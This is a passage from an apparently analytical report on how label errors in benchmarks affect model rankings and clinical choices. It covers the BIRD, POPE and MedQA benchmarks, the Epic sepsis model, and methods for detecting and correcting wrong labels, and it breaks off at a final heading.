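The gaps between most of the models are large enough to remain despite a fair amount of noise. F1 for changes over time was 57.1% for Libra, 56.3% for Maira2, 51.3% for HC-LLM and between 43.1% and 49.6% for the other four. But Libra's lead over Maira2 is within sampling error even on the 1,755 reports in the main comparison, where each score has a margin of error of a little over one point. With only 100 cases, the margin would be about five points.

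These tests could therefore have missed a change in which model ranked first. If Libra and Maira2 swapped places and the other five models kept their ranks, the rank correlation would still be 0.96. The results support ranking these two models above the other five, but not choosing Libra over Maira2.

### Database queries

The ranking changed far more in a study of text-to-SQL agents, programs that use a language model to turn a question into a database query. Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, randomly sampled 100 of the 1,534 questions in the development set of BIRD, a popular benchmark, and found that 48 needed correction. They tested 16 agents on the original and corrected versions, and the rank correlation between the two sets of results was 0.32. With so few agents, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from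 about −0.2 to 0.7.

Contextual-SQL fell from first to seventh, and CHESS rose from seventh to joint first as its score went from 62% to 81%. Agents moved five places on average. The small sample doesn't seem to be the main reason for these changes, because the original ranking on these 100 questions had a correlation of 0.85 with the ranking on the full development set.

Some of the errors favoured particular agents. In several reference queries, the annotators had forgotten the keyword DISTINCT, so the queries counted duplicates. This error explains five of the twelve questions on which CHESS gained a mark when only the reference query changed. Another agent, SFT CodeS-15B, had also omitted DISTINCT on two of the same questions, and it lost both marks after the correction.

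However, the experiment involved more than re-scoring. Besides 41 reference queries, the corrections changed 19 questions and 17 pieces of background information, and the agents ran again on the new versions. On the corrected questions, CHESS gained 26 marks and lost 4, which should have raised its score by 22 points. Its score rose by only 19, so it must have lost three marks on questions that nobody had corrected. Jin and Zhu also had people correct only the reference queries. The resulting order had a correlation of 0.59 with the fully corrected one, so part of the reordering probably came from the other changes. They don't report how the query-only order compares with the original, which would be the closest result to pure re-scoring.

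### Objects in photographs

POPE tests whether models report objects that aren't in a photograph. The answers to its questions, such as whether there is a motorcycle in the image, come from the labels of an older image collection. For *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people relabel all 500 images by consensus. Among the questions originally labeled "yes", 9.3% were wrongly labeled and 13.8% were ambiguous, compared with 1.7% and 4.3% of those labeled "no". Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong labels, deleted the ambiguous questions and compared 17 models on the original and corrected versions.

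The published F1 scores, averaged over POPE's three variants, give a rank correlation of about 0.00 between the old and new orders. The table shows the old winner, the new winner and two models that each rose ten places:

| Model | F1, original labels | Rank | F1, new labels | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 90.1% | 1 | 91.3% | 10 |
| Ovis2-4B | 89.9% | 3 | 94.2% | 1 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 88.7% | 12 | 94.1% | 2 |
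| PaliGemma2-3B | 87.4% | 14 | 92.9% | 4 |

The original labels favoured models that often answered "yes". InternVL2.5-26B answered "yes" to 54% of the questions and InternVL2.5-78B to 44%. The 78B model missed 254 objects according to the original labels but only 78 according to the corrected ones, because most of the others were not in the photograph or were too ambiguous to count.

This is class-dependent noise, under which balanced accuracy should preserve the expected order of the models as long as the label errors are unrelated to the models' answers. The published counts give a rank correlation of nearly 0.5 for balanced accuracy, which is higher than for F1 but far from 1, probably because some models shared the annotators' mistakes. The annotators had labelled a scooter as a motorcycle and parsley as broccoli, and a model that made the same mistakes was marked correct.

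Neuhaus and Hein found that the rankings by precision and by recall each stayed roughly the same after relabelling. F1 combines the two, and relabelling raised recall and generally lowered precision by amounts that differed between models. A researcher who checked only precision or only recall would have missed most of the change in ranking.

### Why some orders held and others collapsed

The table puts the five studies side by side. The correlations for the exam questions and for RePOPE come from the published scores.

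| Study | Models | Labels changed | Rank correlation | First place | Could it have missed a new winner? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northcutt and colleagues, ImageNet | 34 | 1,428 corrected and 1,488 images removed, of 50,000 | Not reported | No change reported | Yes, if the leaders were close, because most errors remained |
| Nananukul and Kejriwal | 12 | 125 questions removed, of 3,076 | Above 0.99 | Unchanged | Yes, if it depended on correcting keys |
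| Wang and colleagues | 7 | Labels from repeat runs, another model or people | Described as high | Not reported | Yes, the top two are nearly tied |
| Jin and Zhu | 16 | 48 questions corrected, of 100 | 0.32 | Changed | No, it found one |
| Neuhaus and Hein | 17 | About 5.5% of labels corrected and 9% of questions removed | About 0.00 | Changed | No, it found one |

The number of label errors explains part of the pattern. Correcting nearly half of a test set, as in the database study, gives the model ranking many chances to change. But the number of errors doesn't explain the RePOPE result, where the share of wrong labels is close to the roughly 6% that the online workers confirmed in ImageNet.

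Whether relabelling changes the ranking depends largely on the gaps between the models' scores. On the medical questions, the twelve models' scores spanned 23 points, and neighbours in the ranking were about two points apart on average. Correcting the labels raised every score by two to three points, so no gap could change by much more than one point. In POPE, all 17 models were within 4.4 points of one another, and neighbours were less than 0.3 points apart. Relabelling changed individual scores by −0.6 to +5.5 points, which was enough to reorder the whole ranking.

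Scores change by such different amounts only when the label errors favour some models over others. Only some of the database agents left out the keyword that the annotators had forgotten, and the photograph models differed in how readily they answered "yes". On more than half of the flagged medical questions, every model had been marked wrong, so those questions favoured none of them.

A hospital can apply the same comparison to its own shortlist of models. It needs to know the gap between the top two and how many marks each would gain or lose under corrected labels. To find the gains and losses, experts need to recheck only the items on which the two models differ. The order can't change unless the number of wrong labels is more than half the lead. If one model learned from the same kind of labels that the test uses, a stable ranking of other models is little reassurance. This was the case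 in EBM-PICO, where correcting the test labels reversed the order of two models on text about trial participants. Relying on a small lead in MedCalc-Bench is also risky, because four models' gains under new labels differed by as much as the original gap between first and last place.

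## Evidence on harm to patients

A wrong test label can harm a patient only if it changes which model scores highest, a hospital deploys that model, and the model does worse on patients than the one it beat. Wrong training labels can do harm more directly, by making the model itself worse. Some evidence supports each of the three steps, but none of the audits or re-scoring studies followed a case through all of them. The closest real case is a sepsis alarm that hundreds of US hospitals installed, and the studies of it do not trace any injury to its labels.

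The effect of label errors on model rankings is the best documented step, since correcting the labels changed which model scored best among both database agents and photograph models. There is less evidence that these errors change which model a hospital chooses. A Dutch hospital chose its software for reading emergency reports by testing it against labelled reports, but there is no sign that a wrong label decided that choice.

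Researchers rarely measure how label errors affect patients. In their review of medical label noise, Wei and colleagues found that studies usually express its impact as a loss of accuracy, AUROC or F1, none of which measures patient outcomes.

### What the wrong choice would cost

In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, 30 missed diagnoses in the labels made model B score higher than model A on accuracy. A hospital that installed B for this reason would miss 30 more ill patients (detecting 60 instead of 90) and raise 27 fewer false alarms (36 instead of 63).

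Whether that is a bad trade depends on the disease and the treatment. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, explain a measure called net benefit that takes this into account. It starts from a treatment threshold, t, which is the lowest probability of disease at which a doctor would act. A doctor who would do up to ten biopsies to find one dangerous cancer has a threshold of 10%. That doctor accepts nine unnecessary biopsies per cancer found, and so treats a missed cancer as nine times worse than a needless biopsy. For n patients:

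net benefit = true positives/n − (false positives/n) × t/(1 − t)

At a 10% threshold, A's net benefit is 0.090 − 0.063/9, or 0.083, and B's is 0.060 − 0.036/9, or 0.056. The difference of 0.027 is equivalent to finding 27 more ill patients per 1,000 with no extra false alarms.

The next table repeats the calculation with the wrong labels. Both models answer only yes or no, so each flags the same patients at every threshold.

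| Labels | A, 10% threshold | B, 10% threshold | A, 40% threshold | B, 40% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 0.083 | 0.056 | 0.048 | 0.036 |
| 30 cases missed, unrelated to either model | 0.053 | 0.036 | 0.003 | 0.006 |
| 30 cases missed, all overlooked by B | 0.053 | 0.056 | 0.003 | 0.036 |

At the 10% threshold, model A still leads when the missed cases are unrelated to either model, so a hospital that compared net benefit would have picked the right model despite the bad labels. The harm came from combining label errors with accuracy, which treats a missed illness and a false alarm as equally bad. This is equivalent to a threshold of 50%, far higher than most doctors would set for a serious disease.

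Label errors can still change which model has the higher net benefit. With correct labels, A has the higher net benefit at any threshold below about 53%, but with the 30 unrelated errors, this is true only below about 37%. Real thresholds can fall on either side of 37%. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) reports that clinicians from different countries proposed thresholds of 5% to 40% for advanced surgery on a possible ovarian cancer. If the labels miss the same patients that B misses, B has a slightly higher net benefit even at a threshold of 10%.

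Accuracy can also mislead when every label is right. Van Calster and colleagues tested a model that estimates the risk of ovarian cancer, then adjusted its probabilities to match the observed frequencies more closely. This improved the probabilities but lowered accuracy and F1 at the 10% threshold. The researchers recommend reporting net benefit, AUROC and plots of the predicted probabilities, and advise against accuracy and F1.

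### Errors concentrated in one group

Label errors can hide a model's failures if they fall mostly on the patients it fails. Suppose that doctors miss a disease more often in women than in men, and that the labels come from the doctors' diagnoses. A test set includes 500 women, 50 of whom are ill, but the doctors diagnosed only 30 of them. Two models do equally well on everyone else:

| | Model C | Model D |
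|---|---|---|
| Flagged, of the 30 diagnosed women | 27 | 27 |
| Flagged, of the 20 undiagnosed women | 3 | 18 |
| True sensitivity in women | 60% | 90% |
| Recorded sensitivity in women | 90% | 90% |

If the doctors diagnosed all the ill men and C also finds 90% of them, an audit that compares sensitivity between the sexes will show no gap. D's 18 correct detections among the undiagnosed women count as false alarms, and C has only three such detections. C therefore scores 15 more marks than D and ranks higher, although it misses 15 more ill women.

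A recent audit of a sepsis model could not have detected this kind of problem. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) checked the model's performance by age, sex, race and ethnicity in four US health systems. They found no large differences beyond those associated with each group's sepsis rate. Women made up 56% of the hospital visits without sepsis but only 45% of those with it. Patients counted as cases only if they had a culture taken and received at least two doses of antibiotics, so anyone whose sepsis went untreated was counted as a non-case. Sepsis may be more common in men, or doctors may overlook it more often in women, but these labels cannot be used to tell which explanation is right.

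Even random label errors affect small groups more. Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics*, flipped up to 30% of the test labels in non-medical data, such as census records and online comments. They measured calibration error, the gap between a model's predicted probabilities and the actual frequencies. In every dataset, this gap changed by a larger percentage in the smallest group than in the largest.

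This is partly because chance matters more in small groups. If 10% of all labels are wrong at random, the error rate in a group of 50 patients will typically be about 4 percentage points above or below 10%, compared with 0.4 points in a group of 5,000. A larger test set would fix this problem, but it would not help the undiagnosed women.

### How far a benchmark ranking predicts clinical performance

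Reversing a benchmark ranking does little harm if the ranking poorly predicted clinical performance. *Questioning Our Questions* (Kim and Yoon, 2025) compared 702 clinical evaluations of 85 language models, drawn from 168 studies, with the models' benchmark scores. MedQA predicted the clinical results best, with a rank correlation of 0.59, but it correlated more strongly with the other medical benchmarks, at 0.81 on average.

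The reported Kendall's correlation between MedQA scores and clinical results was 0.52. This measure is the share of model pairs that are in the same order in both rankings, minus the share that are in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.52 means that the model with the higher MedQA score also did better clinically in 76% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

The figure varies with the kind of task:

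| Clinical task | Number of tasks | Rank correlation with MedQA | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | 5 | 0.80 | 87% |
| Clinical knowledge | 25 | 0.70 | 82% |
| Diagnosis | 26 | 0.70 | 81% |
| Answering patients | 7 | 0.52 | 72% |
| Overall management | 14 | 0.48 | 73% |
| Extracting information | 13 | 0.28 | 60% |

These pairs include very unequal models, such as GPT-4 and small open models from 2023. Among pairs nearly tied on MedQA, the share must be much closer to half. So if a few wrong labels reverse the order of two such models, the expected effect on a hospital's patients is small. Scores on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, had a correlation of 0.54 with the clinical results, almost as high as MedQA's. Much of MedQA's correlation may therefore reflect general ability, which a hospital could judge from many other tests.

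Kim and Yoon overstate how closely the evaluations reflect practice when they describe them as real-world clinical performance. Two-thirds used multiple-choice questions, and the most common materials were written case descriptions, quizzes and board exams. MedQA's correlation was 0.76 with results on board exams, which it closely resembles, and 0.54 with results on case descriptions. None of the evaluations measured whether patients recovered, so the link between benchmark rank and patient outcomes could be even weaker.

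The correlation of 0.59 could also understate how well MedQA predicts these evaluations. Each clinical task compared only 3.6 models on average, and some used as few as 20 items. The researchers also estimated 42% of the medical benchmark scores because nobody had published them. Random error in either set of scores lowers the correlation between them.

The ranking of models matters more when the test closely matches the work they will do. The Dutch hospital tested its models on the same kind of reports they would read every day, so choosing the wrong model would have directly affected its daily work.

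### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is organ damage caused by a severe reaction to infection, and patients do better if treatment starts early. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells medical record software, released a model that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis every few minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

The labels Epic used to develop its sepsis model had two weaknesses, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic counted every case billed as sepsis, although hospitals and departments bill differently. It also set the onset of sepsis at the moment a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, pointed out that this trains a model to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognize, at the time they recognize it, which leaves out the cases they miss.

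Singh's team tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays, using a definition of sepsis closer to the one US health agencies use. Their paper, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), reports an AUROC of 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients went on to have sepsis. It identified only 7% of the patients whose sepsis a clinician had missed, according to MedCity News (2021).

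The billing codes may not be the main reason for the gap. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, studied 77,582 stays at the same hospital. They kept the sepsis labels fixed and changed only which of the model's scores counted. They also built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores and past visits, but not doctors' orders.

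| Scores counted | Epic AUROC | Simple model AUROC | Epic sensitivity | Epic precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | not reported | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 0.60 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 0.51 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of sepsis cases, doctors had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria. Epic's model used antibiotics as an input, so its risk score could rise because a doctor already suspected sepsis. When Kamran and colleagues excluded scores from after doctors suspected sepsis, the model did no better than guessing. Some of the drop, however, occurred because there is less information about a patient early in a stay.

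The two models' ranking also reversed, although every patient's label stayed the same. Epic's model led by 0.02 when scores counted until the patient met the criteria, and trailed by 0.04 when only scores from before treatment counted. Neither model was useful before treatment, but the reversal shows that a ranking can depend on the cutoff time for scores as well as on which patients are labeled ill.

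The early alerts were of little use when measured by net benefit. Alerts have a positive net benefit only if their precision is higher than the treatment threshold. With a precision of 5%, this means staff would have to be willing to assess more than 20 patients to find one case. About 5% of all the patients developed sepsis, so staff would have done as well by picking patients at random.

Differences between hospitals could also explain much of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's. When Wong and colleagues ran the original model in four health systems using one clinical definition, its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. They list several possible reasons for the model's poor results, including non-clinical outcome labels, its use of antibiotics as an input, and limited generalizability.

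The case is therefore only partly about label errors. Some of the billing codes were probably wrong, but an onset time set at the first treatment can be accurate and still be of little use to a hospital. Singh himself said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides differed over the definition.

It's also unclear whether the labels affected which model hospitals chose. Epic's reported scores may have persuaded some, but 56% of US hospitals and health systems already used its software, and a model that comes with the record system is easy to switch on. No published comparison shows that the billing codes led a hospital to choose Epic's model over a better one.

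Kamran and colleagues infer that staff who relied on the alerts might have been slow to treat the 80% of cases that the model didn't flag in time, and that false alarms could have led to needless antibiotics, but they did not measure either effect. They cite a study by Burgin and colleagues that found no improvement in how soon sepsis patients got antibiotics when a hospital used the model. This suggests that the model didn't speed up treatment, but it doesn't show that patients were injured.

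*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2022) reports that Epic later changed its definition of sepsis to match the international consensus. The new version had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 in the four health systems and outperformed the old one in all of them. But Epic had also changed the type of model, and each site had tuned it on its own patients, so the improvement can't be attributed to the better labels alone. Wong and colleagues did not study whether the new version saved lives.

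### Would a hospital notice?

The main argument against worrying about test labels is that hospitals check a model on their own patients and doctors can overrule it. Epic made a version of this argument in 2021, when it responded that the Michigan study lacked the validation and tuning that hospitals need to do before deployment (Tech Brew, 2021).

Good evidence supports checking a model locally. One health system had to set the new version of the Epic sepsis model to alert at a score of 14 to catch 60% of sepsis cases, and another had to set it at 37. University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals in which the original model did worse where sepsis was more common. A hospital can't learn which alert setting it needs, or how well the model will work on its own patients, from a published performance score,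 even one based on perfect labels.

Researchers at a hospital that used the sepsis model eventually exposed its weaknesses. STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory* reports that its alerts were so frequent that doctors ignored them or hospitals turned them off.

But this happened after hospitals had installed the model, and it didn't happen everywhere. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 organizations were still using the original version. Wong and colleagues write that health systems commonly introduce such tools without validating them internally. This seems to conflict with Healthcare Innovation's small survey, in which nearly all the executives said their organizations evaluate outside tools first, though some may have meant a short pilot.

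A short pilot is unlikely to include enough cases to show whether a model works at a hospital. Van Calster and colleagues cite early recommendations of at least 100 to 200 cases of the disease for testing a model. At Michigan's sepsis rate, it would take about 2,000 hospital stays to find 100 cases. The hospital also needs labels for its test. If it takes them from its billing codes, it may repeat the developer's mistake and get a falsely reassuring result.

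Oversight by doctors protects patients better against false alarms than against missed cases. A doctor can examine a patient and dismiss an alert, but the 30 additional patients that model B misses never trigger one. Doctors might still find most of them without an alert. If they found 80%, choosing B would leave six more patients undetected instead of 30. They would probably find very few, however, if the labels were wrong because doctors had already overlooked the same 30 patients.

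## Tests of methods for finding and repairing wrong labels

Few teams can afford to have experts recheck every label in a test set, so most repair methods use software to choose which ones they check. The software finds many real errors but misses many others, and a poor choice of labels to recheck can make the worse model look like the better one.

### Confident learning

Confident learning, a widely used method, needs only the recorded labels and a model's probability for each possible label. Northcutt, Wu and Chuang developed an earlier version for yes-or-no labels (*Learning with Confident Examples*, 2017), and Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang extended it to any number of classes (*Confident Learning*, 2019).

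Suppose a test set has 1,000 chest X-rays, 200 labelled "pneumonia" and 800 labelled "clear". The auditor first needs a probability of pneumonia for every X-ray from a model that did not train on it, since a model may memorize the labels it trains on. The usual method is cross-validation, in which the auditor splits the images into five parts, trains a new model on four, uses it to predict the fifth, and repeats this until every part has been predicted.

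The next step sets a threshold for each class, equal to the average probability that the model gives that class on the items labelled with it. If the average is 0.70 for pneumonia and 0.90 for clear, an X-ray counts as probable pneumonia when the model gives pneumonia a probability of at least 0.70, and as probably clear when it gives clear at least 0.90. X-rays that reach neither threshold are not counted. Separate thresholds keep a model that is overconfident about one diagnosis from reassigning too many items to it.

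The auditor then tabulates recorded labels against probable ones:

| Recorded label | Probable pneumonia | Probably clear | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia (200) | 120 | 30 | 50 |
| Clear (800) | 20 | 480 | 300 |

Of the 150 X-rays labelled "pneumonia" that the model could assign to a class, 30 (20%) look mislabelled, which suggests 40 errors among all 200 X-rays with that label. The same calculation for the second row gives 4% of 800, or 32, for an estimated total of 72 wrong labels. The software ranks the X-rays by how far the probability of the recorded label falls below that of the most likely alternative, and human reviewers check the top 72.

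The proof that this procedure can find all the wrong labels and no others assumes that the chance of an error depends only on the true class. Medical errors often break that assumption. If a doctor overlooked a faint pneumonia and the model also gives pneumonia a low probability, the procedure won't flag the label.

Near-copies can also hide wrong labels. If two near-copies share a wrong label and are in different parts of the data, the model can learn the error from one and predict the same wrong label for the other, which makes the label look correct. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* reports that 35.2% of that benchmark's test documents have a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set. Medical auditors can reduce this risk by keeping all of a patient's images in the same part.

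### How many flags are right

In the 2021 study by Northcutt and colleagues, people confirmed about half of the labels flagged as wrong, but the confirmed share ranged from 15% for handwritten digits to 90% for audio clips. In *Wake Vision* (2024), a set of images for testing small vision models, only 12% to 16% of the flagged labels were wrong, and the team concluded that it could not clean the labels without people.

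Much of this variation could come from how common errors are. Suppose a method flags 90% of wrong labels and 5% of correct ones. In a set of 1,000 labels with 200 errors, it flags 180 wrong labels and 40 correct ones, so 82% of its flags are right. If only 20 labels are wrong, it flags 18 of them and 49 correct ones, so 27% of its flags are right.

The flags also miss many errors. In ImageNet, experts found label problems in 41% of the flagged images they reviewed and 16% of the unflagged ones. About 89% of images had no flag, so the flags covered only about a quarter of the faulty labels.

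In *Machine Learning and Explainable Artificial Intelligence Using Counterfactual Explanations*, Dindorf, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) tested confident learning on medical labels. Four experts had judged whether 1,149 people had a hunched or hollow back, with one expert per person. Two experts then re-rated the cases that confident learning flagged, without seeing the original labels, and a third joined them if they disagreed. The corrections raised the number of hunched backs from 420 to 424 and of hollow backs from 411 to 423, and the model's measured performance improved significantly.

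That improvement is weak evidence that the corrected labels are better. The same kind of model was used to select the cases for review, mostly ones where its prediction differed from the label, so nearly any correction would raise its score. Posture is also hard to judge. Dindorf and colleagues cite an earlier study in which agreement between examiners had a kappa of only 0.16.

A blinded review by physicians gives stronger support to the general idea of using a model to find suspect labels. *Detecting Miscoded Diabetes Diagnosis Codes in Electronic Health Records for Quality Improvement* describes 64 patients for whom a neural network confidently disagreed with the recorded diabetes diagnosis. At least three physicians reviewed each case, and the panel agreed with the network on 52, including 37 of the 39 cases where the panel was highly confident.

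When a case is unusual, a correct label can be flagged as wrong, and reviewers may mistakenly confirm the error. *Towards Reliable Dermatology Evaluation Benchmarks* (2023) gives the example of a melanoma without pigment, which can look mislabelled even though a biopsy has confirmed it. The team counted an error only when all its experts agreed, and left any correction to the curators of each dataset.

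*Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) compares a newer method with confident learning in 11 non-medical settings. Confident learning separated wrong labels from correct ones with an average AUROC of 0.969, against 0.958 for the new method, a difference that could be due to chance. The new method did better in every run with asymmetric errors, such as when missed diagnoses outnumber false ones.

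### Which suspect labels to recheck first

Some labels take far more expert time than others, because reviewers disagree and need more opinions. Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues (2022), in *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints*, therefore rank labels by a score that rises with the likelihood of an error and falls with the difficulty of the case. For an item with one recorded label:

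score = −ln(probability of the recorded label) − entropy of the model's probabilities

Entropy measures how uncertain the model's prediction is. If the model gives a 95% chance of pneumonia to an X-ray labelled "clear", the score is 3.00 − 0.20, or 2.80. If it gives a 60% chance to another X-ray with the same label, the score is 0.92 − 0.67, or 0.24. Reviewers therefore get the first X-ray much sooner.

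In simulations on photographs and chest X-rays, this approach corrected labels up to four times as effectively as random selection. It is designed to correct as many labels as possible, not to find the better model. Two good models will often agree on clear-cut cases and differ on ambiguous ones, which this score ranks last.

Bernhardt and colleagues also give an example of how noisy labels can lead to choosing the wrong model. On photographs with 40% of the labels wrong, one classifier scored 46.5% and another 45.9%. On the correct labels, the first scored 65.8% and the second 69.9%.

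### Ensembles of language models

A language model can check labels without being trained on the dataset. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) used four models, including GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2, to check whether short texts agreed with their sources. They gave each model four differently worded prompts, averaged the resulting probabilities, and looked for items where the average pointed with high confidence to a different label from the recorded one. Two of the researchers then judged those items without seeing the recorded label or the models' answer.

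Reviewers found errors in 6% to 21% of the labels in samples of 160 items from each of four datasets. The published rates imply that the reviewers sided with the models in slightly under half of the cases where the models disagreed with the original labels. Among the disagreements where the models were more than 95% confident, the models were right more than two-thirds of the time.

Correcting the labels changed the ranking of nine models. GPT-4 rose from third to first as its AUROC went from 0.81 to 0.93. DeBERTa-v3, a smaller model trained on the datasets' original labels, fell from second to eighth. It had probably learned some of the labellers' mistakes.

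But the procedure also favoured GPT-4, which had helped to choose the items for review. On these yes-or-no questions, a label could change only to match the ensemble's answer, and wrong labels that already matched it stayed in place. The corrections may be sound, but it is unfair to use them to rank GPT-4 against models outside the ensemble.

The largest recent medical example is a check of CT-RATE, a public collection of chest CT scans. In *Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels* (2026), Yamagishi, Takamatsu and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to extract 18 findings from 24,434 radiology reports. Its output matched 96.4% of the existing labels. Radiologists reviewed samples of the mismatches and judged GPT-5.4 correct in 72 of 97 cases in a general sample and 91 of 99 cases involving enlarged lymph nodes.

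Those shares describe only disputed labels. The team also had radiologists label 100 randomly chosen reports, on which the existing labels had an average F1 of 93.8%. GPT-5.4 scored 95.1%, and a majority vote of three language models scored 96.0%. This improvement is much smaller than one would expect from the results on disputed labels. It is also only an improvement in how accurately the labels reflect the written reports, not the scans themselves.

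Lymph nodes account for about a third of the disagreements. Many reports mention small nodes without calling them diseased, so defining the finding more clearly could settle more labels than reviewing them one by one.

### When the corrector resembles a contestant

The main objection to using a model to correct labels is circularity, since the corrected labels may favour models that make the same mistakes. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues, 2025) simulated this kind of evaluation with 10,000 cases and calculated the best and worst outcomes.

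Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 patients are ill, and that a language model labels both ill and healthy patients with 95% accuracy. It labels 1,400 patients as ill, of whom 450 are healthy. Of those 1,400, a perfect diagnostic model flags only the 950 who are ill, so its recorded sensitivity is 68%. A model with a true sensitivity and specificity of 90% has a recorded sensitivity of 64% if its errors are unrelated to the labeller's. If its false alarms include all 450 wrongly labelled healthy patients, its recorded sensitivity is 93%, far above the perfect model's.

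Language models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports substantially more overlap among accurate models and among those from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also finds that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and warns that this could make models used as judges more biased towards models like themselves.

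A model correcting labels may defer to the old label if it can see it. The second round of relabelling for MedCalc-Bench prevented this by hiding the old label. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* acknowledges that this does not address mistakes that models share.

Another reply is to mix models from different developers. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much this helps when models judge which of two answers is better. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of r:

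effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The judges in the main panel of ten had a correlation of 0.21, making the panel equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had a correlation of 0.56 and were equivalent to only 1.4, so choosing models from different companies did little to make the judges independent. A panel of six leading models and five small open ones was equivalent to 3.8. Its majority vote was more accurate than that of the three leading models on one dataset (71% against 68%) but less accurate on another (91.5% against 93.3%).

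Expert checks of items that no model flagged are the best way to address the concern that all the models may share the same mistakes, because such checks can reveal those mistakes. *Evaluating Language Models for Biomedical Fact-Checking* describes a check of this kind on a database of cancer gene variants, in which reviewers read random samples of both flagged and unflagged entries. Nananukul and Kejriwal did a similar check of 60 exam questions, but used another language model instead of experts. It found no errors, though even a perfect auditor could find none in a sample that small if the true error rate were as high as 5%.

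Who makes the final decision also matters. In *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models*, a junior radiologist and language models marked possible errors, and a senior radiologist could reject any of the models' suggestions. This keeps the models' false flags out of the labels if the senior radiologist doesn't defer to the models.

### Spending 100 physician reviews

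Suppose a hospital is choosing between models A and B on a yes-or-no test of 1,000 patients and can pay for 100 physician reviews. A scores 86% and B scores 84%. The last column of the table is unknown to the hospital:

| Which model matches the label | Patients | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Only A | 60 | 18 |
| Only B | 40 | 4 |
| Both | 800 | 32 |
| Neither | 100 | 16 |

In all, 70 labels (7%) are wrong. What the hospital learns depends on which patients the physicians review:

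| Patients reviewed | Wrong labels found | Share of reviewed labels that are wrong | Lead after correcting them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of 100 | About 7 | 7% | A by about 17 patients |
| All 100 discordant items | 22 | 22% | B by 8 patients |
| 100 that A missed, including all 40 that B got right | About 14 | 14% | A by 28 patients |

Reviewing the discordant items, which only one model got right, is the best test of the choice between models, because no other correction on a yes-or-no test can change the gap between their scores. Correcting the 18 wrong labels that favoured A and the 4 that favoured B changes the count on these items from 60–40 in A's favour to 54–46 in B's. On an exam with more than two options, the physicians should also review questions that both models missed with different answers, since a correction could make one of them right.

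The 22% is not a reliable estimate of the error rate of the whole test, because models tend to disagree on hard or mislabelled items. The random sample gives an unbiased estimate, but with 7 errors in 100 items, the true rate could be from about 3% to 14%. The sample also includes only about ten items on which the models disagree, too few to settle the comparison.

A hospital that wants both answers can split its budget, for example by reviewing 60 randomly chosen discordant items and 40 randomly chosen others. To estimate the overall error rate, it should weight each group's rate by the group's share of the test set. If discordant items make up 10% of the set, and 22% of their labels and 5.3% of the others are wrong, the overall rate is 0.1 × 22% + 0.9 × 5.3%, or about 7%. The same approach works when there are more discordant items than the physicians can review.

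The physicians should not see the recorded label, the models' answers or the reason for choosing each patient. Having two physicians review each patient and adjudicating their disagreements gives more reliable verdicts but at least halves the number of patients they can review.

### Reviewing only what the favourite missed

The last row of the table shows the bias from rechecking only a favoured model's apparent mistakes. On a yes-or-no test, each label corrected among A's apparent mistakes raises A's score. The recheck never covers the 18 wrong labels that A matched and B did not. A's score rises to about 87.4%, although its true accuracy is 83.0%.

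Teams often unintentionally favor a model when they correct labels, because its mismatches with the labels are the obvious place to look for errors. *Large language models can extract metadata for annotation of human neuroimaging publications* reports that reviewing a model's mismatches with human annotations raised its measured accuracy from 95.6% to 97.7%. Some of the human errors were surely real, but the review could not have found cases where the model and the annotators were both wrong.

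Reviewing only selected cases can also make labels look far worse than they are. In *Impact of Gold-Standard Label Errors on Evaluating Performance of Deep Learning Models*, experts rechecked eye photographs where a model and the human labels disagreed about diabetic eye disease. They overturned 560 of 880 positive labels (63.6%) and 140 of 2,710 negative ones (5.2%). Those rates apply to disputed photographs, so the share of wrong labels among all photographs labeled positive could be much lower.

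Checking the labels on every item that either model got wrong removes the most obvious bias in comparing the two. Items where both models' answers matched the label still go unchecked, so both scores may be too high even if the models are ranked correctly.

### What a careful comparison reports

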